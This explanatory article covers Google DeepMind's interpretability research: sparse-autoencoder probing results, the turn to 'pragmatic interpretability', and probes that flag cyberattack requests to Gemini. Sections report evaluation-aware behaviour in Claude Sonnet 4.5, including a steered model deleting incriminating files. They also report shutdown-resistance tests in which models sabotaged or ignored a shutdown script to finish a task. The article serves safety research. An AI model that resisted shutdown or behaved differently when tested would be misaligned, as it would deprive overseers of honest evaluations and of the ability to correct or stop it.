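# Google DeepMind's interpretability team and its turn to practical work on Gemini

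## Why the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, 2024 to March 2025

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, tries to explain the behaviour of language models such as Gemini from their internal computations. In 2024 the team concentrated on one technique, the sparse autoencoder. In 2025 it cut back that research and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team calls its new approach "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under this approach, researchers start from a safety problem, measure progress on a task, and use whatever method works.

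Nanda's team is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, a larger group under Rohin Shah that aims to reduce existential risks from AI, according to Farquhar and Shah (2026) in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called mechanistic interpretability one of the group's three big bets. At the time, the group shared a parent organisation with Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for current Gemini models.

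In the July talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) said the field's core hypothesis was that networks learn algorithms people could understand, but that nothing in training pushes networks to make those algorithms legible. He compared reverse-engineering a network to working on a compiled program with only the machine instructions and no readable source code. Early attempts had mixed results. Shah and colleagues reported good progress on how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, gets from knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question to naming the right letter. A project to explain, neuron by neuron, how models recall facts did not reach its goal. By April 2024, the team's two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing basic science on them, according to a progress update from Google DeepMind.

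### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations must contain any information the model has computed about the text so far. The residual stream is the main channel that carries them from one layer to the next.

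The simplest way to get information out of activations is with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand prompts labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations, and fits the classifier to the labels. A linear probe uses one weighted sum of the activations, so it takes very little compute to train or run. But the researcher must know beforehand what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

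A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It takes a vector of activations x and computes from it a much longer vector f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a latent, and each latent has its own fixed direction in the space of activations. Adding up these directions, each in proportion to its latent's value, gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their SAEs to minimise

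L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error and ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents. The constant λ sets the trade-off between them. A larger λ gives a description of each activation vector that uses fewer latents but is less accurate.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were based on a hypothesis, supported by some evidence, that a good part of a language model's activations consists of sums of a few meaningful directions from a very large set. If so, an SAE might recover that set. At best, its latents would be the model's true concepts, and a researcher could identify what the model was representing without having to guess it first. Lieberum and colleagues listed possible applications, including explaining unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous agents, but also called the technique immature.

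The team invested heavily in SAEs. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of smaller models whose weights Google publishes. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Producing it took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. But nobody had a way to check the result, because there is no list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with. Researchers had mostly scored SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity, the two quantities that training already optimises.

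### The harmful-intent experiment

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from Nanda's team, published the results of a different kind of check. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to serve the ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. So they looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which SAEs seemed likely to beat the standard method (the baseline). They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests on test data that differed in kind from the training data (out of distribution).

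The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat-tuned version of Gemma 2, and read its activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. Harmful requests came from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreak prompts, which are meant to bypass a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. It also put harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text. The team labelled each request by what the user wanted, whether or not the model would have refused. The out-of-distribution set came from other datasets, plus jailbreaks and innocent instructions kept out of training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

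The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution, which left an SAE almost no room to improve on it. The authors had not expected a simple probe to do so well on a task that looks this complex.

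Probes on SAE latents did worse than the ordinary probe. A probe on one latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on k latents, with k between 2 and 50, could, but Smith and colleagues give two figures for how many latents are needed. They put it at about 20 in their summary, but in their detailed results 5 latents close most of the gap to the ordinary probe, usually leaving a small one. They may be using different standards of fit in the two passages. More importantly, in both passages, probes on several latents did almost perfectly on data like the training data but distinctly worse out of distribution.

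The SAEs may have performed poorly because of their training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary pretraining text, with none of the model's replies in conversation, so they might have missed concepts specific to chat. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both methods helped by similar amounts. With fine-tuning, the best single latent came close to the linear probe in some cases, but overall the improvement closed only about half the gap.

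In another test, the team applied an ordinary linear probe, with no limit on the number of latents, to the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations. The table shows how much worse this probe performed than one on the residual stream.

| SAE | Training | Test, in distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

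The reconstruction was nearly as good as the original on familiar data, but the loss from using it was about twenty times larger, or more, on unfamiliar data. The SAE had apparently discarded something that a probe needs to generalise, and the team could not have told from the reconstruction error alone that this part mattered.

### Why the authors had expected the opposite

SAE probes predictably did worse than linear probes on familiar data, since a linear probe learns from labels and an SAE does not. Smith and colleagues had hoped that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data. A probe with access to every activation can pick up any regularity that separates the training examples, including accidental patterns in the dataset. The team had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger or violence, and that a good SAE would represent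 each concept with one latent or a small cluster of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then pick the relevant concepts and ignore the accidental patterns.

The team offered several explanations for why SAEs had not beaten a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, and suspected a mixture. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. If it is a simple function, the SAEs may have learned the component concepts badly or missed some of them. The dictionary may also represent accidental regularities as cleanly as real ones, so that limiting the number of latents does not favour the real ones. Training better SAEs could fix poorly learned concepts, but it would not help with this task if harmful intent has no compact description in the model's own terms. The experiment could not distinguish between these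 two cases, and in hindsight the team was no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe here.

SAEs did help the team prepare the data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early version, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless dataset included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other differences in formatting, which also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed. The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless it had read through the data. However, a larger study had just shown that a simpler method can also expose artefacts of this kind.

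### The same question on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, from identifying front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The study was not fully independent of the DeepMind team, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan were among its authors and its main results also used Gemma Scope. But it was much broader, and the researchers repeated the core results with a different model and different SAEs.

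They tested SAE probes in conditions where an ordinary probe should struggle: very few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. With enough SAEs and settings, some SAE probe will beat the baseline on a given test set by luck. To avoid counting such lucky wins, in most of the comparisons they simulated a practitioner who picks the best of five standard methods on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the final test score. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve average performance in any of the harder conditions either.

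In one case from the study, a latent that appeared to stand for mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but the figure dropped to 0.64 when the test prompts were translated into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for the English text but would have misled anyone who took the latent for the model's concept of a living room.

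Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had earlier found that SAE probes using every token in the prompt had a slight advantage on a biology task. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar effect. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when reading only the last token, and on 19.6% when using all tokens. When they gave the baseline a sensible way to use all tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. The study's lead authors, Subhash and Josh, wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising SAE results had repeatedly shrunk or vanished once they worked hard enough on the baseline.

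Their results on faulty data were more favourable to SAEs. One latent led them to suspect that many labels in a standard grammar dataset were wrong. Another showed that, in a collection of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could also find both problems with logistic regression, a standard form of linear probe, by examining which text it responded to most strongly. Subhash and Josh still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this, partly because a public website already displays the latents with descriptions. They also thought logistic regression might miss an artefact that was only the second or third strongest signal.

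### Marks's objection

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks, who had published his own work with SAEs, thought that these experiments mostly did not test what SAEs are for. Even if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, sparse probes on its latents might generalise no better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, a claim about classification that he had seen no strong reason to believe beforehand. He valued the negative results but thought it a mistake to present them as a limitation of SAEs in particular.

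Nanda told Marks that the probing work was only one reason he had changed his mind. Several attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks, including removing knowledge from models, had failed. SAEs had also shown defects, such as missing concepts and latents that fail to activate when they should. The few successes seemed to him niche or contrived, or were in discovery, and he thought good uses would be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. He also defended testing SAEs on detecting harmful intent, which safety researchers need to do. He would have been content with an SAE that performed nearly as well as the linear probe, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAEs were poor.

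Marks accepted much of this but drew a wider conclusion from part of it. He argued that when a simple method that involves no interpretability beats an SAE, the result should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. A linear probe used only as a classifier is such a method, because it doesn't show its users what the model is doing. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the harmful-intent experiment, agreed with most of the argument and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

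Marks seems to be right about the logic of sparse probing, and Smith and colleagues partly concede this when they doubt that an optimal SAE would have won. His objection is weaker against the test on reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the SAE preserved and still did worse out of distribution. That result concerns the decomposition itself, but it shows only that something useful was missing, not whether the latents that were present stood for real concepts. The case for cutting back therefore rests mainly on the accumulated evidence Nanda described and on a judgement about priorities that no single experiment could settle.

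### Discovery, the remaining use

Both sides thought SAEs might help find things nobody had thought to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), again including Nanda and Conmy, tested one version of this idea in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Model diffing means finding systematic differences between two models, such as an old and a new release. The researchers collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the SAE method, a separate model with an SAE processes the answers, and the latents whose activity differs most between the two sets become candidate differences. In the rival method, an ordinary language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the software groups the descriptions and summarises each group.

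Across three pairs of models, the two methods' findings were about equally accurate, widely applicable and interesting. The plain language-model method described differences at a more useful level. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that one used more tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up tables in plain text. Only the language-model method detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave far shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens against 496. The SAE method was better at detecting small details such as mathematical notation. Neither detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption hardly ever showed in the answers. Both methods read only the models' output, so the study leaves open what SAEs can discover inside a model. It does remove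 some of the advantage that SAEs still had after the negative results of 2025.

### What "deprioritise" meant

The team decided to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before it published the evidence for doing so. In a February 2025 hiring post for a new subteam on applied interpretability, Google DeepMind already mentioned that the team had "recently de-prioritised sparse autoencoder research" after disappointing results. In the March post, Smith and colleagues said they would stop, at least for the time being, trying to understand and improve SAEs as a research programme in its own right. They thought the field had somewhat over-invested in the technique and that it was unlikely to transform interpretability soon, if ever. They would still use SAEs for exploratory work such as debugging datasets or investigating strange behaviour, and said they might return to the research if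 someone made real progress on the known defects. They urged others to study those defects instead of chasing better scores for reconstruction and sparsity. They planned to work on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before they answer. Shah and Farquhar (2026) later wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had moved most of its effort to other topics.

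The team continued to build SAEs for others to use. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announced a new collection for every size of Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project used about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, and the company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The collection covers every layer of both the base and chat versions, and includes transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what a part of the network does to its input. The SAEs use a penalty on latents that are active too often, similar to the remedy Smith and colleagues had tried in March. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools, and said it hoped the research community would find them useful.

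## The new approach: the problem first, the method second, 2025

In February 2025, Google DeepMind announced an applied interpretability subteam within Nanda's team. Its task was to make the models people use safer, with techniques that work on a model's internals (its weights and activations). Arthur Conmy would run the subteam, which would start with only him and one new colleague.

New staff could expect to spend about half their time on new research and half on implementing existing methods, often with other Google teams. Conmy had already helped one of these teams, Gemini Safety, use model internals against violations of current safety policies. The project's stakes were fairly low, but it got such methods working in the highly optimised code that runs Gemini, so later projects would take much less work. Another partner, Frontier Safety, which tests models for dangerous capabilities,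 was building monitors to detect people using a deployed model for cyberattacks. The subteam expected to implement and test the probes. Unlike further training, a probe does not risk changing the model's behaviour, so it could be the better choice even if it was less accurate.

If a technique that used the model's internals did no better than a simple alternative, such as changing the developer's standing instructions to the model, the subteam was supposed to move to a different problem. Staff might sometimes have to apply a known method to meet a short-term need. Conmy, Nanda and Shah would decide which of these projects to accept, judging them by their value for AGI safety rather than by commercial incentives.

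Nanda's expectations had also changed by July, when he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer hoped interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models, and saw it as one useful tool among many. In December the team published its general case for working differently, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's index of the team's posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, lists eight authors for it, including Josh Engels, who had co-led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.

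### North Stars and proxy tasks

The team worried most about how easily researchers fool themselves about their progress. In hindsight, it thought its first six months of work on SAEs had taught it little about whether SAEs could make a model's activations interpretable. In December, Google DeepMind recommended that every project have a "North Star" and a "proxy task". A North Star is a goal that would directly help AGI go well, but it usually concerns future models, so nobody can work on it directly. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for that goal on today's models.

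One of the team's examples starts from the need to judge whether future models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Tests will not show this if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The North Star is therefore to stop models from changing their behaviour in this way, and the proxy task is to suppress the change in a current model that already does it. Before adopting a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star, and choose a different task if it would not.

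Even a good proxy can mislead if researchers optimise too hard for it. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team advised researchers to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without advancing the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when success on it no longer indicated progress. The team saw a similar problem in a study it thought was great, in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. The team noted that those researchers had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not find a real hidden goal.

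In a focused project, the researchers choose the proxy task near the start. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns from fine-tuning when the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. Their proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example had the cue and prevent it from learning the cue, without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the part of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept while the model trained.

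In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity and use the proxy task at the end as a check. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also supervised by the team, compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Venhoff and Arcuschin suspected that the base model could already do this, but not reliably at the right points. They tested this by having the base model write the text and using the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

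The team recommended a time limit for exploration and aimed for two weeks in its own work, though it accepted that slow or expensive experiments need longer. A researcher who has found no proxy task by then can extend the period once, by a fixed amount, or try something else. The final check should make sense to someone outside interpretability. For example, showing that steering a model with a certain direction makes it blackmail people more often is better evidence than finding an SAE latent with a plausible label.

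In both kinds of project, researchers should try the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, training a probe, and reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Another is the prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team would welcome a complicated method that beat these on an important task. But it had found that every added complication brings more code, more settings and more places for errors, and it expected people not to use tools that were too complicated.

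### Why the team changed course

The team changed its approach partly because models had become more interesting to study. Before 2025, according to Google DeepMind, researchers had theorised about models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but had seen only minor signs of such recognition. By the end of the year, they could study the behaviour in a leading commercial model. They had also become better at training models to have dangerous traits, which gives investigators a known answer to check their findings against.

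The team was also disappointed with progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. SAE reconstructions still contained errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one component of a network, other components often compensated, which made it hard to tell what the first one did. Long chains of thought made reverse-engineering even harder. The companion post *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* estimated that a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps of computation for one token, but about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. Most existing tools study the computation behind one token and treat the preceding text as fixed.

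Meanwhile, partial understanding had produced useful results. The team thought that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which interpretability had made little progress. It was willing to leave that tail unexplained. It thought ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, and that researchers should judge it by results on tasks. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five years.

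The team adopted a wider definition of its subject along with the new goal. It calls work "mechanistic" if it concerns a model's internals, and "interpretability" if it involves understanding or explaining the model's behaviour. The team had previously limited itself to work that was both, but now accepted work that was either. This still excluded standard machine learning, which is neither.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
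|---|---|---|
| With internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering; probes used as monitors |
| Without internals | Reading the chain of thought; prefill attacks | Standard machine learning |

The team no longer thought that methods using a model's internals were inherently more rigorous. Its two most detailed safety examples fall outside mechanistic interpretability in the old sense. In the first, researchers at Anthropic used internals mainly to control a model. In the second, the team explained Gemini's behaviour without examining its internals.

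### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios in which an AI agent has a motive and an opportunity to do wrong, for example by deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took no misaligned action in any of them. But more than 80% of the time, it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness".

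To estimate what the model would do if it believed the scenarios were real, Anthropic's researchers used steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations. They obtained one direction by subtracting the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario". They made four directions from pairs of prompts like this one, and took ten more from SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They suppressed these directions one at a time while the model responded to the scenarios.

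Steering with each of the tested directions made the model mention tests much less often, but the effect on its conduct was less consistent. Most directions produced misaligned actions in either none of the scenarios or 1–5% of them. The highest rate was 8–9%, which is where Google DeepMind's December figure of "roughly 8%" comes from. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, had a rate of about 11%.

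Anthropic also ran two other sets of tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent, or one or a few cases, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate was above 40%. In a set about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero whatever the researchers did. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some of the model's apparent improvement, but not all of it.

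The DeepMind team made stronger claims than Anthropic had. It acknowledged that steering had only partly solved the problem, but wrote that the ability to evaluate a frontier model had broken and that interpretability researchers "were able to fix it". It described Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic had found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspected that recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

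Steering may also have caused the misbehaviour directly. If a direction represents both "this is a test" and something about acting ethically, suppressing it would make the model behave worse even if awareness of the test had never influenced its conduct. Both companies raised this possibility and thought it unlikely. Anthropic pointed out that its pairs of prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour. It also steered with ten randomly chosen SAE latents at the same strength as the other latents, and these produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that disturbing the model is not enough to make it misbehave, but it does not rule out that the chosen directions contain something related to ethics. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the decision. Without steering, the model usually did reason before misbehaving, and Anthropic allowed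 that steering might have impaired its reasoning.

The DeepMind team also wrote that the best method in this case was a direction from a single pair of prompts, which SAEs had not beaten despite the effort the field had put into them. In Anthropic's results, the methods were closer in performance than this suggests. When another AI model tested Sonnet 4.5 in longer conversations, the directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour included the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content and the direction from the fictional and real sentences. SAEs had also helped to find the problem, because latents related to fake content had become more active on these tests during training. The case still supports the team's advice to try simple methods first, since two short prompts gave results comparable to those of a trained SAE.

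Anthropic's steering work is a weaker example of starting from a proxy task. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, told the DeepMind team that it began with curiosity about what steering would do. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during research. Here, aiming for a higher rate of misalignment would have been a mistake, because it would have favoured directions with harmful side effects. The 8–9% figure may have a milder form of the same problem, because it is the highest result from many directions.

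In December the DeepMind team could not think of a method it expected to do better than steering here. As an alternative, *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026) proposes training models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about how the models behave in real use. In five cases, this training closed 70–100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment.

Steering is also less informative for some models than for others, as the team explained in *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026). If a model behaves perfectly in tests, any misbehaviour that steering reveals is worth reporting, even though it may be a side effect of the steering. Gemini often misbehaves in such tests, sometimes because it takes them for puzzles. If steering made Gemini behave better, that would be only weak evidence that it was aligned.

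### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's investigation of Gemini concerned a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task, and that OpenAI's o3 did so frequently. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. The DeepMind team, at Shah's suggestion, recreated the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the results in 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

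In this test, the model solves a series of maths problems. It runs a command to get each problem, and must submit all its answers at the end. The third time it runs the command, it also receives a warning that running the command again will shut the machine down, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The team counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage as a failure.

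The team began by reading Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini was told to allow the shutdown and did not comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The team inferred that the prompt had not made clear to Gemini which instruction had priority. To test this, they changed the prompt and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the user told Gemini | Immediate compliance |
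|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |

In another version, Gemini received the shutdown instruction only after submitting its answers, and it complied every time. The clarified prompts also worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. These results fit the team's explanation well, but the clarified prompt also included an instruction to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes stopped doing anything, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. The strict measure had counted this as non-compliance. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from clearer directions about how to comply.

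Gemini also often considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge rather than real. It did so in 89% of the cases in which it failed to comply after an advance warning. One of the investigators later compared Gemini to a person in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game early, and who may well assume that the real puzzle is to get around this.

When Palisade also clarified its instructions, compliance increased greatly, but some resistance remained. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than the team's prompts. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the DeepMind team's clarification. The team could not examine those models, but speculated in December that training on code might attract them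 to anything resembling a coding puzzle, such as disabling a script.

A reader of the original post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader thought Gemini had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and that this reasoning applies to almost any goal. Explicit instructions had merely outweighed it, the reader argued, and nobody could write an instruction against every harmful step that a model might find useful. A team member replied that protecting one assigned task is different from seeking to survive in all situations, and that only the first was needed to explain the results. Both accounts predict what the team observed, so the experiment can't distinguish between them, but it is evidence against a self-preservation drive strong enough to override clear instructions. The team originally concluded that the test had too many confounding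 factors to be good evidence of self-preservation, and that Gemini might still have a mild preference for it. That conclusion is more defensible than the team's December summary, that Gemini "was simply confused".

The team's wider purpose was to practise distinguishing a scheming model from a confused one. Google DeepMind gave the example of a future model that puts a security flaw into important monitoring code. If the model did so on purpose, its developers would need to raise the alarm and have rigorous evidence to persuade others to act. The team thought interpretability was much better suited to investigating one suspicious act than to proving that a model is safe in general.

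### Applied and pragmatic work

Conmy's subteam and the method set out in December both favour simple techniques and strict baselines, but Google DeepMind denied that pragmatic interpretability was just applied interpretability under another name. The goal of applied work is to solve the task itself, so a monitor for misuse succeeds if it catches misuse. Pragmatic work uses tasks on today's models to test progress towards making future systems safe, so suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is valuable mainly if the method is likely to work on more capable models. Nanda also denied that the two were the same in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, and stressed that research driven by curiosity still had a place.

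The team included applied interpretability among the areas it wanted people to work on, with success measured by whether people who are not interpretability researchers use the result. The team valued this feedback, provided that users chose a tool because it was useful and not just because they found interpretability exciting. It also called the work a "diversifying bet" because, if many of its ideas about AGI turned out to be wrong, the work would at least have made existing models safer.

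Gemini's developers therefore use only part of the team's work. When Frontier Safety needs a monitor for cyberattacks, it can compare a probe with the alternatives and reject the probe. When the team investigates why Gemini avoids a shutdown, it studies the model itself. The developers may learn to write clearer instructions, but the team judges the project by what it learns about investigating future models. Even in applied work, Conmy, Nanda and Shah choose the projects, not the developers.

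The team also denied that it had changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and said it had a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact as it thought best. Its choice of projects probably can't show whether this is true, because a misuse monitor that is reliable and cheap to run would serve both AGI safety and Google's business.

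## What the team has done for Gemini, 2025 and 2026

Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Conmy's applied subteam had planned to work on this task with Frontier Safety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team designed and tested such probes. The project fits a wider change in the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which by July 2026 was focusing "more on landing things in production", according to Shah and Farquhar.

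### Why probes are cheap

Determined users can get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so developers also monitor the requests themselves. They can have a second language model read each one, but if that model is about as capable as the first, this could double the cost of running the system. A probe costs far less because it uses activations that Gemini already has to compute to answer, so the only extra work is the probe's own small calculation. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model used as a classifier.

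They studied requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read its activations at one layer near the middle of the model. Requests for help with a cyberattack are hard to detect because they can look much like requests from someone defending a network, and somewhat like ordinary programming. A linear probe had been almost perfect in the team's harmful-intent experiment of March 2025, even on unfamiliar data, but it did much worse here, especially on very long prompts.

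### Why averaging fails on long prompts

A probe gives every token a score and must then combine the scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest way is to take the mean:

f_mean = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is the list of weights the probe has learned. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few of them. Suppose ten consecutive tokens score +10 each and the other 999,990 score −1 each. The mean is then about −0.9999, almost the same as it would be without the harmful request.

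The team's solution was to average over short stretches of text and keep only the highest average. For each position t, the probe computes a weighted mean over the ten tokens that end there:

r_t = (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ) / (Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

f_max = max_t r_t

In these formulas, vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is the weight the probe gives that token, computed from the activations. If the weights are equal, the best window in the invented example scores +10, however much harmless text surrounds it. The full probe first passes the activations through a small neural network and has ten separate sets of scores and weights.

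Using the highest score of any single token would be even simpler, but a prompt of a million tokens then has a million chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. Other such probes did far better, so false alarms also depend on how the probe learns its scores.

### The test and its results

Training a probe directly on long prompts worked well, but the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, and the workarounds made training 22 times as expensive. The team therefore trained its new probes only on short prompts and conversations, and kept the long prompts for the final test. It made the long prompts by combining requests with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

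The harmless data included ordinary coding requests and questions that only resemble attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The team set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had the largest weight, 50, because almost all requests are harmless. Missed attacks had a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The probe that the team selected for further experiments, which uses the ten-token windows, wrongly flagged 0.7% of short coding requests, or 7,000 per million.

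The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data.

| Classifier | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (weighted mean over all tokens) | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
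| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, as expected from the arithmetic. Learned weights alone hardly helped, but the ten-token windows solved most of the problem without any long training data. Flash and Pro still had the lowest overall errors. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their probe outperformed all the language models, but their own results give that variant an error of 2.50%, so it beat only the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 3.71%. The overall figures also don't follow directly from the stated weights, which give about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash when applied to the published error rates. The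 calculation may include a step that the formula leaves out, but Flash has a lower error than the selected probe either way.

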